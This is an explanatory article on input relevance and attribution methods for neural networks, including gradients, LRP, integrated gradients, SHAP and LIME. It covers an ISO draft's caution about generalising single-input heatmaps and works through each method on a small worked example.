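# Input relevance analysis for neural networks: why results for single inputs are hard to generalise across a domain

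## What input relevance is, and the claim that it does not generalise

Input relevance analysis is a group of techniques for estimating how much each part of an input influenced a neural network's output. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. A neural network is made of many simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Training sets the weights from examples, so the finished network contains no readable list of rules. Relevance analysis partly makes up for this by scoring each part of a particular input. In a draft standard of December 2025, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks, Part 3*, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) warns that results for single inputs are hard to generalise to other inputs, and that generalising them amplifies the bias of the person who interprets them.

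ISO (2023), in Part 2 of the same series, describes an image classifier that takes the pixel intensities of a photograph, computes a probability for each class in a fixed list (car, airplane and so on) and returns the most probable class. Suppose it receives a photograph of a car in a sunlit street and returns "car". A relevance method gives every pixel a number, and software displays the numbers over the photograph as a heatmap. The heatmap is brightest over the wheels, so the developer concludes that the network recognises cars by their wheels. The next photograph shows a car up to its doors in snow. The network may still return "car", perhaps because of the roofline, or it may return something else. The developer cannot tell which from the first heatmap, because it records only the calculation on the first photograph.

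### Relevance, domain and robustness

A neural network is a function f. Its input x is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …), called input dimensions or features, and its output f(x) is a number such as the probability of "car". A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three intensities per pixel, so d is 150,528. The relevance score Rᵢ(x), or attribution, measures how much dimension i contributed to f(x). The d scores for one input form its relevance map, and a heatmap is a picture of that map.

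The relevance score depends on the input x as well as on the function f. For a weighted sum such as f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ by one unit always raises the output by 3, so one calculation gives the effect for every input. For f(x) = x₁x₂, the same step changes the output by x₂, which is zero for some inputs and large for others. Neural networks apply non-linear functions throughout, and the effect of one dimension generally depends on the values of the others.

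ISO defines relevance in Part 2 as the "ordered relative importance of an input's impact on the output", compared with all the other inputs. "Input" here must mean a single input dimension. The definition describes a ranking, which holds less information than the scores behind it. Three dimensions with scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 have the same order as three with scores of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, although the first output depends almost entirely on one dimension and the second depends about equally on all three.

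The domain is the set of inputs that a network's makers intend it to handle. They describe it by setting bounds on the inputs' attributes. Part 2 gives the example of a face detector for faces at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. The bounded set can still be enormous, because there are up to 256³ⁿ different colour images with n pixels at the usual 8 bits per colour. ISO adds in Part 3 that the frequency of each kind of input also matters. If a speech recogniser's makers expect equal numbers of male and female speakers, but 80% of the speakers in use are male, its measured performance can change even though every recording is of a familiar kind.

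ISO (2021), the overview of assessment methods that forms Part 1 of the series, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Stability is narrower and means that the output stays the same under specified changes to the input. A system can have one without the other. A traffic-light classifier that keeps returning "red" after the light turns green is stable but wrong. Noise may also make a classifier fail on some photographs it used to get right and succeed on others it used to get wrong, so that its accuracy holds steady while many individual outputs change. Part 1 still treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness, since it makes a system's output more predictable.

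*Local* and *global* describe how many of the possible inputs a statement covers. A local robustness property concerns the neighbourhood of one test input. In ISO's example in Part 2, the classifier must return "car" for every image produced by rotating one photograph of a car by up to 5 degrees. Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can sometimes establish such a property, but Part 2 warns that the guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to state when each input dimension has its own meaning, as in air traffic collision avoidance, than when the dimensions are pixels.

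Explanations can also be local or global. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO, 2025), technical specification TS 6254, defines a local explanation as one that describes how a model arrived at a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model arrives at its predictions in general, for instance through a list of rules. A local explanation may therefore cover less than a local robustness guarantee, which holds for every input in a neighbourhood. A relevance map covers one input until somebody shows that it also holds for the neighbours. Even a proof about all the slightly rotated versions of one photograph does not extend to the next photograph, so a heatmap of the first photograph alone is a weaker basis for conclusions about the next.

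### The draft standard and its four-step argument

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission develop the robustness series through a joint committee on artificial intelligence. Part 1 sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical methods, which measure a network's behaviour on samples of data. Statistical methods do not provide proofs, but they can explore a large input space more widely than formal methods can.

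An organisation that follows ISO's draft of Part 3 has to define the intended domain and the conditions to which the network should be robust, set thresholds before testing, and cover as much of the domain as possible with representative data. The draft also lists four ways to specify what the network should do when conditions change: stability, sensitivity, reachability and relevance. Sensitivity concerns how far the output or the model's confidence may vary, and reachability concerns whether an agent the network controls can arrive at a given set of states.

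The text is not final, so its wording on relevance could change before publication. ISO's catalogue page lists Part 3 as under development at stage 40.60, the close of voting on the draft, and the Serbian standards body's entry for the ISO project gives the same stage and dates it to 28 April 2026. A draft international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and a final draft then goes to a second ballot under the same rule, as ISO (2026) explains in its August *ISO Update*.

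As it stands, the relevance subclause takes up two short paragraphs. The first gives the purpose. Analysing the influence of inputs on outputs helps to decide whether an output is acceptable, to measure how robust the system stays when its input varies, and to let human operators understand the output. The second paragraph holds the warning, which breaks down into four steps:

1. The analysis applies interpretability techniques to each input in the dataset separately, so each result is valid for one input at a time.
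2. Interpretations can vary widely from one input to another, which can make it difficult to generalise across a domain of high dimensionality, or even across part of one.
3. A person interprets each relevance result, and that interpretation is subjective.
4. Generalising from the results therefore amplifies the bias that this person brings.

The first paragraph offers relevance analysis as a way to assess robustness, which is a claim about a domain. But the second paragraph describes results that each apply to one input and do not readily generalise to the domain.

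Some steps in this argument need more evidence than others. That each result belongs to one input is true almost by definition, since someone computes the map at a particular x. This alone does not prevent generalising, because every statistical test in the draft also begins with single inputs. To test stability against typing errors, for example, an evaluator swaps neighbouring characters in many sentences and reports the percentage of sentences for which the output changed. A pass or a fail is easy to count, but a map of 150,528 numbers needs a further summary or a person's judgement before it can contribute to an overall result. The argument therefore depends mainly on the variation between inputs and on the role of the human reader.

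The step about variation is a loosely worded factual claim about networks. High dimensionality certainly leaves more room for inputs to differ and makes it harder to check enough of them, but it does not by itself make relevance vary. A weighted sum of a million numbers has the same weights everywhere, and a curved function of a single number can have a different slope at every point. The phrase "domain dimensionality" is also ambiguous. It may mean the number of attributes that describe the domain, such as weather and lighting, or the number d of values in each input. A dozen attributes may be enough to describe a driving camera's domain, while each of its images contains millions of values.

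A second ambiguity concerns what varies. ISO's TS 6254 distinguishes an explanation, which expresses the reasons for a decision in a form that people can understand, from an interpretation, which is the understanding a person arrives at. Part 3 cites TS 6254 when it writes that "one interpretation can vary widely from one input to another". Under TS 6254's definition, this sentence is about people's understanding, but in the ordinary technical sense of "interpretation" it is about the scores. If the scores vary, the cause is the network or the scoring method, and one can measure the variation without readers. If people's understanding varies while the scores stay similar, the cause is the reader, and a different scoring method may not help.

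The step about subjectivity is odd in a document on statistical methods. In Part 1, ISO distinguishes statistical methods, which give reproducible measures on specified datasets, from empirical methods, which may not be reproducible because they include subjective assessment. By that distinction, a procedure that ends with a person looking at heatmaps is at least partly empirical, however many heatmaps there are and however carefully someone sampled the inputs.

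The word "amplifies" in the conclusion is too strong for the earlier steps to support. If the developer in the car example tends to see wheels in every heatmap, a summary of a thousand heatmaps would have the same bias, and readers might trust it more because of the large number. For the bias to grow, something else has to happen, such as the developer skipping heatmaps that do not fit, and the draft does not name such a mechanism.

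The subclause also offers no evidence for any of the four steps. It refers only to TS 6254, for the techniques. The draft's bibliography has 18 entries, which cover related standards and research on adversarial examples, statistical estimates of failure, uncertainty and cross-validation. None is an experiment on how relevance scores vary or on how people read them. This is not unusual in a standard, since committees write down what their members agree on, but it means the warning is expert opinion until someone compares it with results from elsewhere.

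The draft also warns evaluators that generalising from heatmaps in a robustness assessment is risky, but gives them no minimum number of inputs, no method for combining the maps and no test for the reader's bias. For reachability, ISO advises organisations to use statistical methods only when the output space has few enough dimensions, and with enough sequences to cover the possibilities. The relevance subclause contains no comparable limit. The later part of the draft, on measuring robustness and setting thresholds, names stability, sensitivity and reachability among the properties its methods suit, but not relevance.

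Readers have to consult TS 6254, which ISO published in September 2025, for the techniques themselves. It is a guide to explanation methods for developers, users, auditors and regulators, and robustness is only one of the purposes it mentions. Relevance scores fall under what it calls feature-based explanations, which describe a model's behaviour in terms of its input features, for instance by measuring how much each feature contributed to the output for one data point. For methods that analyse a model after training, it has separate sections on local and global ones. Part 3's relevance subclause does not cover global methods, so its argument applies to attempts to generalise from single-input results and leaves open whether a method designed for the whole domain would do better.

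TS 6254 also allows an explanation for an end user to put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is sensible for someone who wants to know what to change in a loan application, but it is a poor basis for a robustness claim, which needs the explanation to match what the network does. The committee also considered how readers might respond to explanations. The contents list of a March 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) has headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation and excessive persuasion.

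## How relevance scores are computed for a single input

Several methods compute the relevance score Rᵢ(x), and they can give different numbers for the same network and input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of these differences to choices that have to be made before the calculation starts, such as which input represents a feature's absence. Software usually supplies a default, so the person reading the heatmap may not know that there was a choice.

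A network small enough to work through by hand makes the differences visible. It has two inputs and a single neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and returns the result, or zero if the result is negative. The constant −1 is its bias, and the cut-off at zero makes it a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of larger networks. For the input (1, 0.5), the output is 0.5. Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to zero, since f(1, 0) = f(0, 0.5) = 0. The methods below divide the credit for the output of 0.5 between the two features in different ways.

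Most of them compare the input x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. The baseline here is (0, 0), where the output is 0. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x) − f(x′)

In the example, complete scores must therefore add up to 0.5.

### The gradient and gradient times input

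The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all of them, so the gradient needs the least computation of these methods. The user chooses which output to differentiate and whether to keep the signs; a saliency map shows only the absolute values. At (1, 0.5) the neuron is active, so the gradient is (1, 1).

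The gradient shows how to change the output, which is different from showing what produced it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a scooter. The gradient is large over the empty street because drawing scooter-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter", even though the empty street is not evidence of one.

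Multiplying each derivative by the feature's own value turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between an input's gradient and its contribution to the output. Its example is a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 would come from the first.

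For a weighted sum like this one, gradient times input gives exact contributions relative to zero. For the small network, it gives scores of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, three times the actual output. The calculation extends the slope at the input (1, 0.5) back to the origin as though the neuron were active throughout, but the neuron is inactive whenever the features add up to less than 1.

Gradient-based scores can also understate a feature's relevance. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output has risen by 0.993 from its value at zero and has almost levelled off. The derivative there is only 0.034, so the gradient and gradient times input both give the feature a relevance score close to zero.

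### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by its baseline value)

In the small network, removing either feature takes the output from 0.5 to 0, so the occlusion scores are (0.5, 0.5) and add up to 1. Occlusion counts the same 0.5 twice because both features were necessary for it. It undercounts when either feature alone is enough to produce the output. For example, if a network returns the larger of two inputs and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both scores are zero.

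Occlusion is the easiest of these methods to explain, since every score is the result of an experiment on the network. But it needs at least one run of the network per feature, which is slow for an image with 150,528 values. Users therefore cover whole patches, and have to choose the size of the patches and what to fill them with. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were larger.

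### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output. The output neuron receives a relevance equal to its own value, and the algorithm passes this amount down through the network until it reaches the input. At each step, a neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ links it to neuron j, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and the basic rule is

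Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The conservation rule of LRP requires the relevance scores in each layer to add up to the same total as those in the layer above. If every layer satisfies this rule, the scores of the input features add up to the output f(x), so LRP explains why the output is f(x) instead of zero.

In the small network, the features contribute 1 and 0.5 to the neuron's sum. The neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to x₁ and one third to x₂, which gives (0.33, 0.17). This version of the rule leaves out the bias, but Ancona and colleagues analyse one that includes it in the denominator, which is then 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. With that version, x₁ receives (1/0.5) · 0.5 = 1 and x₂ receives 0.5. Gradient times input gives the same scores, and Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when all the non-linear units are ReLUs. Relevance is still conserved if we count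 the −1 assigned to the bias, but a heatmap has no pixel on which to show it.

A rule like this becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. One remedy is to add a small constant ε to the denominator, which makes conservation only approximate. Another is to separate the positive and negative contributions and give each group a fixed weight. The user has to choose among these rules, often separately for different layers. Samek and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no single rule suits every model and dataset equally well.

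### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients corrects the main fault of gradient times input, its reliance on the slope at a single point. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, the software computes the gradient at between 20 and 300 points on the line, averages it for each feature and multiplies the average by the feature's change along the line. In the small network, the line runs through (α, 0.5α). The neuron stays inactive until 1.5α exceeds 1, so the gradient is (0, 0) for the first two thirds of the line and (1, 1) for the last third. The average gradient is therefore 1/3 for both features. Feature x₁ changes by 1 and x₂ by 0.5, so the scores are (0.33, 0.17).

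The scores add up to 0.5. The method satisfies completeness for any differentiable function because the small changes in output along a line add up to the total change between its ends. Completeness guarantees only the total, so a curved path between the same two points would give the same total but could divide it differently among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey list variants whose paths avoid flat regions or go from a blurred image to a sharp one.

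The baseline affects the scores even more directly. If the user picks (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), only x₂ changes along the line and the scores become (0, 0.5). Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. For images, a common default baseline is an entirely black picture. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so the black tyres of a car would receive no relevance however much the network relied on them. This makes the default a poor choice for finding out whether a classifier recognises cars by their wheels. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image, though an average image can be unlike any photograph the network was trained on.

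Because the score for x is computed along the line, it also depends on how the function behaves far from x. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1, without the cut-off at zero, is identical to the small network near (1, 0.5). But its slope is (1, 1) along the whole line, so its integrated gradients are (1, 0.5). Two networks can therefore behave identically around an input and have different relevance scores there.

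### Shapley values, SHAP and the background data

Lloyd Shapley's formula of 1953 divides the joint winnings of a team among its members. Applied to a network, it starts with all features absent and adds them one at a time in a random order. Each feature receives the change in output that occurs when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. The score is then

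Rᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain feature i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features arrive before it. The small network has only two orders. If x₁ arrives first it adds nothing and x₂ then adds 0.5; in the other order the roles swap. The average is (0.25, 0.25), which is complete.

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four of the following conditions. The scores must be complete, features with interchangeable effects must score equally, a feature that never changes v must score zero, and when two games are added, each feature's score must be the sum of its scores in the two games. The proof assumes that v is given, but a network does not come with one. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so whoever computes the scores has to choose what replaces it.

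SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a family of methods from 2017, usually replaces the missing values with values from a sample of other inputs, called the background data, and averages the results. Suppose the background data for the small network are the two points (0, 0) and (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25) relative to the first point and (0, 0.5) relative to the second, so SHAP returns their average, (0.125, 0.375). Adding the second point halves the score for x₁, although the network and the input have not changed.

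The user must also decide whether to fill each gap independently of the features that are present. If two columns of a table always hold the same value and a network reads only the first, independent filling, called interventional, gives all the credit to the first column. Conditional filling draws only values that fit the known ones, so the second column reveals the first and the two columns share the credit equally. Interventional scores describe what the network uses, so they are better for debugging, but computing them requires running the network on combinations that never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists still disagree over which version to prefer, and ask anyone who publishes Shapley scores to state which one they used.

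An exact calculation for d features needs 2^d values of v, so it is generally impractical above about 20 features. KernelSHAP instead estimates the scores from a sample of feature sets. TreeSHAP computes them exactly, but only for models built from decision trees.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) shows that background data can make the scores for a patient in one group depend on how the model behaves for patients in another. The researchers generated artificial records for three groups of patients, A, B and C, with two measurements per patient, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome to predict. In one dataset the outcome followed X₁ + 0.2X₂ for everybody. In the other, groups A and B kept this relationship but the 5,000 patients in group C followed X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. The researchers then used SHAP to explain the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A. SHAP gave X₂ a positive score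 with the first dataset and a negative score with the second. The reversal also appeared when they replaced the trained networks with the exact formulas, so imperfect training was not the cause.

Gajewski and colleagues regard this as an inherent flaw in SHAP. A milder reading is that SHAP compares the patient with the whole population, and the population changed. Either way, the score was local only in that it belonged to one patient. It did not describe how the network behaved on inputs close to that patient's.

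An alternative, VARSHAP, adds random noise around the patient's own values and measures how much the variance of the output shrinks when one feature stays fixed. Its scores for the group A patient were more consistent across the two datasets. However, the scores divide up the variance of the output instead of the output itself, so they do not show whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. The dataset still has some influence on the scores, because the amount of noise added to each feature depends on how much that feature varies in the training data. The user sets the overall scale of the noise, which determines the size of the neighbourhood around the patient's values.

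### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the network near one input with a model simple enough to read. It generates altered versions z of the input, runs the network on each, and weights the results by how close z is to x. It then looks for the simple function g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) is the closeness weight and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the relevance scores. They describe the best simple approximation in the chosen neighbourhood, so the user mainly has to decide how to alter the input and how quickly the weights should fall with distance.

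In the small network, these decisions can change the scores by a factor of four. Suppose the altered versions are the four combinations of each feature being present or set to zero, and there is no penalty. With equal weights, the best-fitting coefficients are (0.25, 0.25). If the weight halves with every feature removed, they are (0.33, 0.33), and the scores are no longer complete. If the altered versions are tiny movements around (1, 0.5), the regression gives the gradient, (1, 1). KernelSHAP is the same kind of regression, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

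A straight-line fit like LIME's can be inaccurate where the network's output bends sharply. Gajewski and colleagues tested LIME on the function |X₁ + X₂| with a third feature that had no effect. Near the bend, LIME gave a substantial share of the relevance to the irrelevant feature, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none. The researchers attribute this to LIME's assumption of linearity. Chance probably contributed too, because LIME fits its line to a finite random sample. Samek, Arras and colleagues note in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that LIME's result may depend on which sample it draws.

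### Why correct calculations disagree

The table collects the scores for the small network at (1, 0.5), with (0, 0) as the baseline where the method needs one.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | no |
| LRP, bias included | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| LRP, bias left out | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 | yes |
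| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 | yes |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| LIME, weight halved per removed feature | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | no |

Both sets of scores are calculated correctly. The output of 0.5 requires both features, and no fact about the network determines how to split a joint effect. Shapley values split it evenly because both features are equally necessary. Integrated gradients gives x₁ twice as much as x₂ because x₁ moves twice as far from the baseline while the neuron is active. Both methods satisfy completeness, so that property cannot be used to choose between them.

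Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n, which holds when the scores of every set of n features add up to the fall in output when all n are removed together. For the small network, Sensitivity-1 requires the scores (0.5, 0.5), because removing either feature lowers the output by 0.5. Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to total 0.5, because removing both features also lowers the output by 0.5. No pair of scores meets both requirements. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compared, which include occlusion, integrated gradients and a version of LRP, satisfy the property for every n only if the network behaves linearly. In that case, the methods all give the same scores.

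They also measured how closely each method came to the property on real networks for images and text. For each input, they removed a hundred random sets of features of a given size and correlated the fall in output with the summed scores of the removed features. Occlusion did best on very small sets and became less accurate as the sets grew, while integrated gradients was better at capturing the combined effect of many features. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed almost perfectly, because each word contributed to the result more or less independently. As a rough practical rule, occlusion is the direct way to test what would happen if one feature disappeared, while a complete method, with its baseline stated, is more suitable for dividing a whole prediction among its features.

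### The input-shift experiment

In 2017 many researchers still treated such differences as a sign that some methods were unreliable. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues made this case in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) with an experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on images whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks had identical weights, gave identical outputs for corresponding images and were both 98.3% accurate.

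The gradient maps were identical too, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros were different. In the small network, the same shift changes the input from (1, 0.5) to (0, −0.5) and the formula to max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1), so the output is still 0.5 and the gradient is still (1, 1). Gradient times input changes from (1, 0.5) to (0, −0.5) because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input.

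Integrated gradients kept its original map when the baseline was a black image in both encodings, but Kindermans and colleagues showed that a black baseline does not always preserve the map. They drew a cat, calculated the constant pattern that would make gradient times input produce it, added a weakened version of the pattern to every image and again adjusted the biases. The digit remained visible and the network's outputs stayed the same, but the maps from LRP and from integrated gradients, with either a black or a zero baseline, now showed a cat. PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference point from how the data vary, was not affected.

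The experiment is sound, but "unreliable" is not quite the right conclusion. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. If the researchers had added the cat pattern to the baseline as well as to the image, the difference between the two would have stayed the same, and so would the integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey take roughly this view, treating dependence on a baseline as a failure only when the user does not state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. This is still a danger in practice, because gradient times input has no visible baseline setting, and someone who changes how a data pipeline scales pixels has no reason to suspect that the heatmaps will change.

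### Testing heatmaps by perturbing the image

If methods disagree, one could try to find out which is most faithful to the network. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed an early test that needs no human judge. A heatmap ranks the regions of an image from most to least relevant. The test destroys the regions in that order and watches the classifier's score. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k regions have gone, the result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

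AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

The sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of SUN397, ILSVRC2012 and MIT Places. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, ahead of deconvolution (an older backward-pass method) and the gradient. On SUN397 the gradient did worse than a random ranking. The researchers suggest that those images were too different from the classifier's training images for its gradient to mean much.

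This was a considerable improvement on judging heatmaps by eye, but the test has two weaknesses. First, it uses only the order of the scores. In the small network, removing either feature first takes the output to zero, so every ranking receives the same AOPC and the test cannot distinguish between the rows in the table. The second, larger weakness is that a photograph with squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data, so the squares themselves may lower the classifier's score, whatever they cover.

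Sarpong and Commey describe three later tests of relevance scores. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the most relevant features from the data, trains a new network and checks whether its accuracy falls by more than after random deletions. Retraining prevents the network from being confused by inputs with missing features, but every measurement requires a full training run, and the retrained network is not the one being explained. Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler test, which replaces the network's weights with random numbers. If a relevance map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, failed this test. Bastings and colleagues planted known shortcuts in text data, confirmed that the network used them and checked whether the relevance scores ranked them near the top. Only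 this last test compares the scores with a known answer, and it covers just the planted shortcuts.

Perturbation tests, like the methods they evaluate, require a choice of replacement value, and their results can depend on it. In *VARSHAP*, for example, Gajewski and colleagues ranked eight versions of SHAP, LIME and VARSHAP on a measure called faithfulness correlation. KernelSHAP with background data came first, with an average rank of 2.13, and the LIME versions came last, with ranks between 6.38 and 7.50. On a variant of the measure labelled "black", which presumably sets removed features to black, KernelSHAP fell to last place with 6.63, and two LIME versions came first with 3.13 and 3.25. The paper's summary, which favours VARSHAP overall, averages over such reversals. A claim that one method is more faithful than another should therefore specify the replacement value.

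### Disagreement in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed reported running into disagreements between explanations in their daily work. This is a share of people, so it does not show how many predictions are affected. Sarpong and Commey, summarising the same research, put the median rank correlation between methods below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Krishna et al. (2024), the published version of the study, also asked data scientists online how they resolve such disagreements and found that they often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

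*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, alongside accuracy. The resulting network's explanations conflict less, but the approach changes the network itself, so it does not help with a network that is already in use. Since the methods agree on linear functions, such training may simply favour networks that behave more linearly.

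*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies a different kind of conflict, in which models of different types make the same predictions but can have different attributions. The table with two identical columns is an extreme case. A model that uses the first column and a model that uses the second make the same prediction for every record, yet interventional Shapley values assign relevance to different columns. An explanation of one model is therefore poor evidence about another, even when their predictions have always matched.

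When two methods give conflicting results for the same network, Sarpong and Commey suggest a sequence of checks. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their baselines and ways of filling gaps in the input, and then estimates how much of the difference comes from sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement. By this standard, a conflict between a saliency map and KernelSHAP reveals little about the network, because the two measure different quantities. The advice is sensible, but the user must still decide which quantity to measure. A low correlation between methods is also still a problem for anyone who has been treating them as interchangeable.

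### Transformers and language models

Most of these methods date from a period when image classifiers were the main test case. Current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly mix information between them. Attention weights control how much information each token receives from every other token. Researchers disagree about whether these weights can serve as relevance scores, and Sarpong and Commey review the objections. Some researchers have found quite different sets of attention weights that lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights do not identify what the prediction depended on. Others defend attention as one of several plausible accounts of a prediction.

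Two methods go further than reading the attention weights directly. Attention rollout combines the weights across the whole network. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents a token keeping its own information, and multiplies the results together. It still ignores everything the network does outside attention. Transformer relevance propagation extends LRP to both attention and the other components, and keeps the conservation rule. Integrated gradients can also be used on text, but a word cannot fade gradually to zero as a pixel can. The calculation therefore runs on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network, and the points along the line from the baseline to the input generally don't correspond to any word.

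A text generator produces an answer token by token, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The user has to pick a single number to explain, such as the probability of one particular token, and decide whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents. Computing gradients takes a lot of computing power for models with around a trillion parameters. Scores for single tokens also miss effects that arise only when tokens are combined. In "not good", neither word alone carries the meaning of the phrase, and any split of the credit between them is as arbitrary as the split between x₁ and x₂ in the small network.

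Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, but their literature search ended in April 2025 and covered almost nothing published after 2024.

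## How much relevance changes from one input to the next

All the scores calculated so far for the small network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) are for the input (1, 0.5), where the gradient is (1, 1). At (0.4, 0.5) the features add up to only 0.9, so the neuron is inactive and the gradient is (0, 0). The gradient is (1, 1) wherever the features add up to more than 1 and (0, 0) wherever they add up to less, so it changes abruptly where the sum crosses 1. The inputs (0.5, 0.501) and (0.5, 0.499) lie on either side of this boundary. Their outputs differ by only 0.001, but the gradient is (1, 1) at the first input and (0, 0) at the second.

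### Linear pieces and curvature

A larger ReLU network combines many such neurons, each of which is either active or inactive for a given input. As long as none of them switches, the whole network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant. The input space is therefore divided into many regions, and the gradient is constant inside each region but can jump at the border. In deep networks these jumps can be so frequent that the gradients at nearby inputs look almost unrelated. Sarpong and Commey call this effect gradient shattering and compare it to white noise.

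Some scores change smoothly where the gradient jumps. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. When an input has just crossed a border, only a tiny part of that line is on the new side, so the scores barely change. Each feature's score is about 0.0005 at (0.5, 0.501) and 0 at (0.5, 0.499). Between the same two inputs, the gradient times input scores drop from (0.5, 0.501) to (0, 0).

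In networks with smooth activation functions, the gradient changes gradually, at a speed that depends on the curvature of f. The Hessian H describes this curvature. It is a table of second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and for a small change δ in the input,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

where ∇f is the gradient. A weighted sum has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes. High curvature can be almost invisible in the outputs. The function x + 0.001 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but moving x by about 0.003 can take its slope from 2 to 0.

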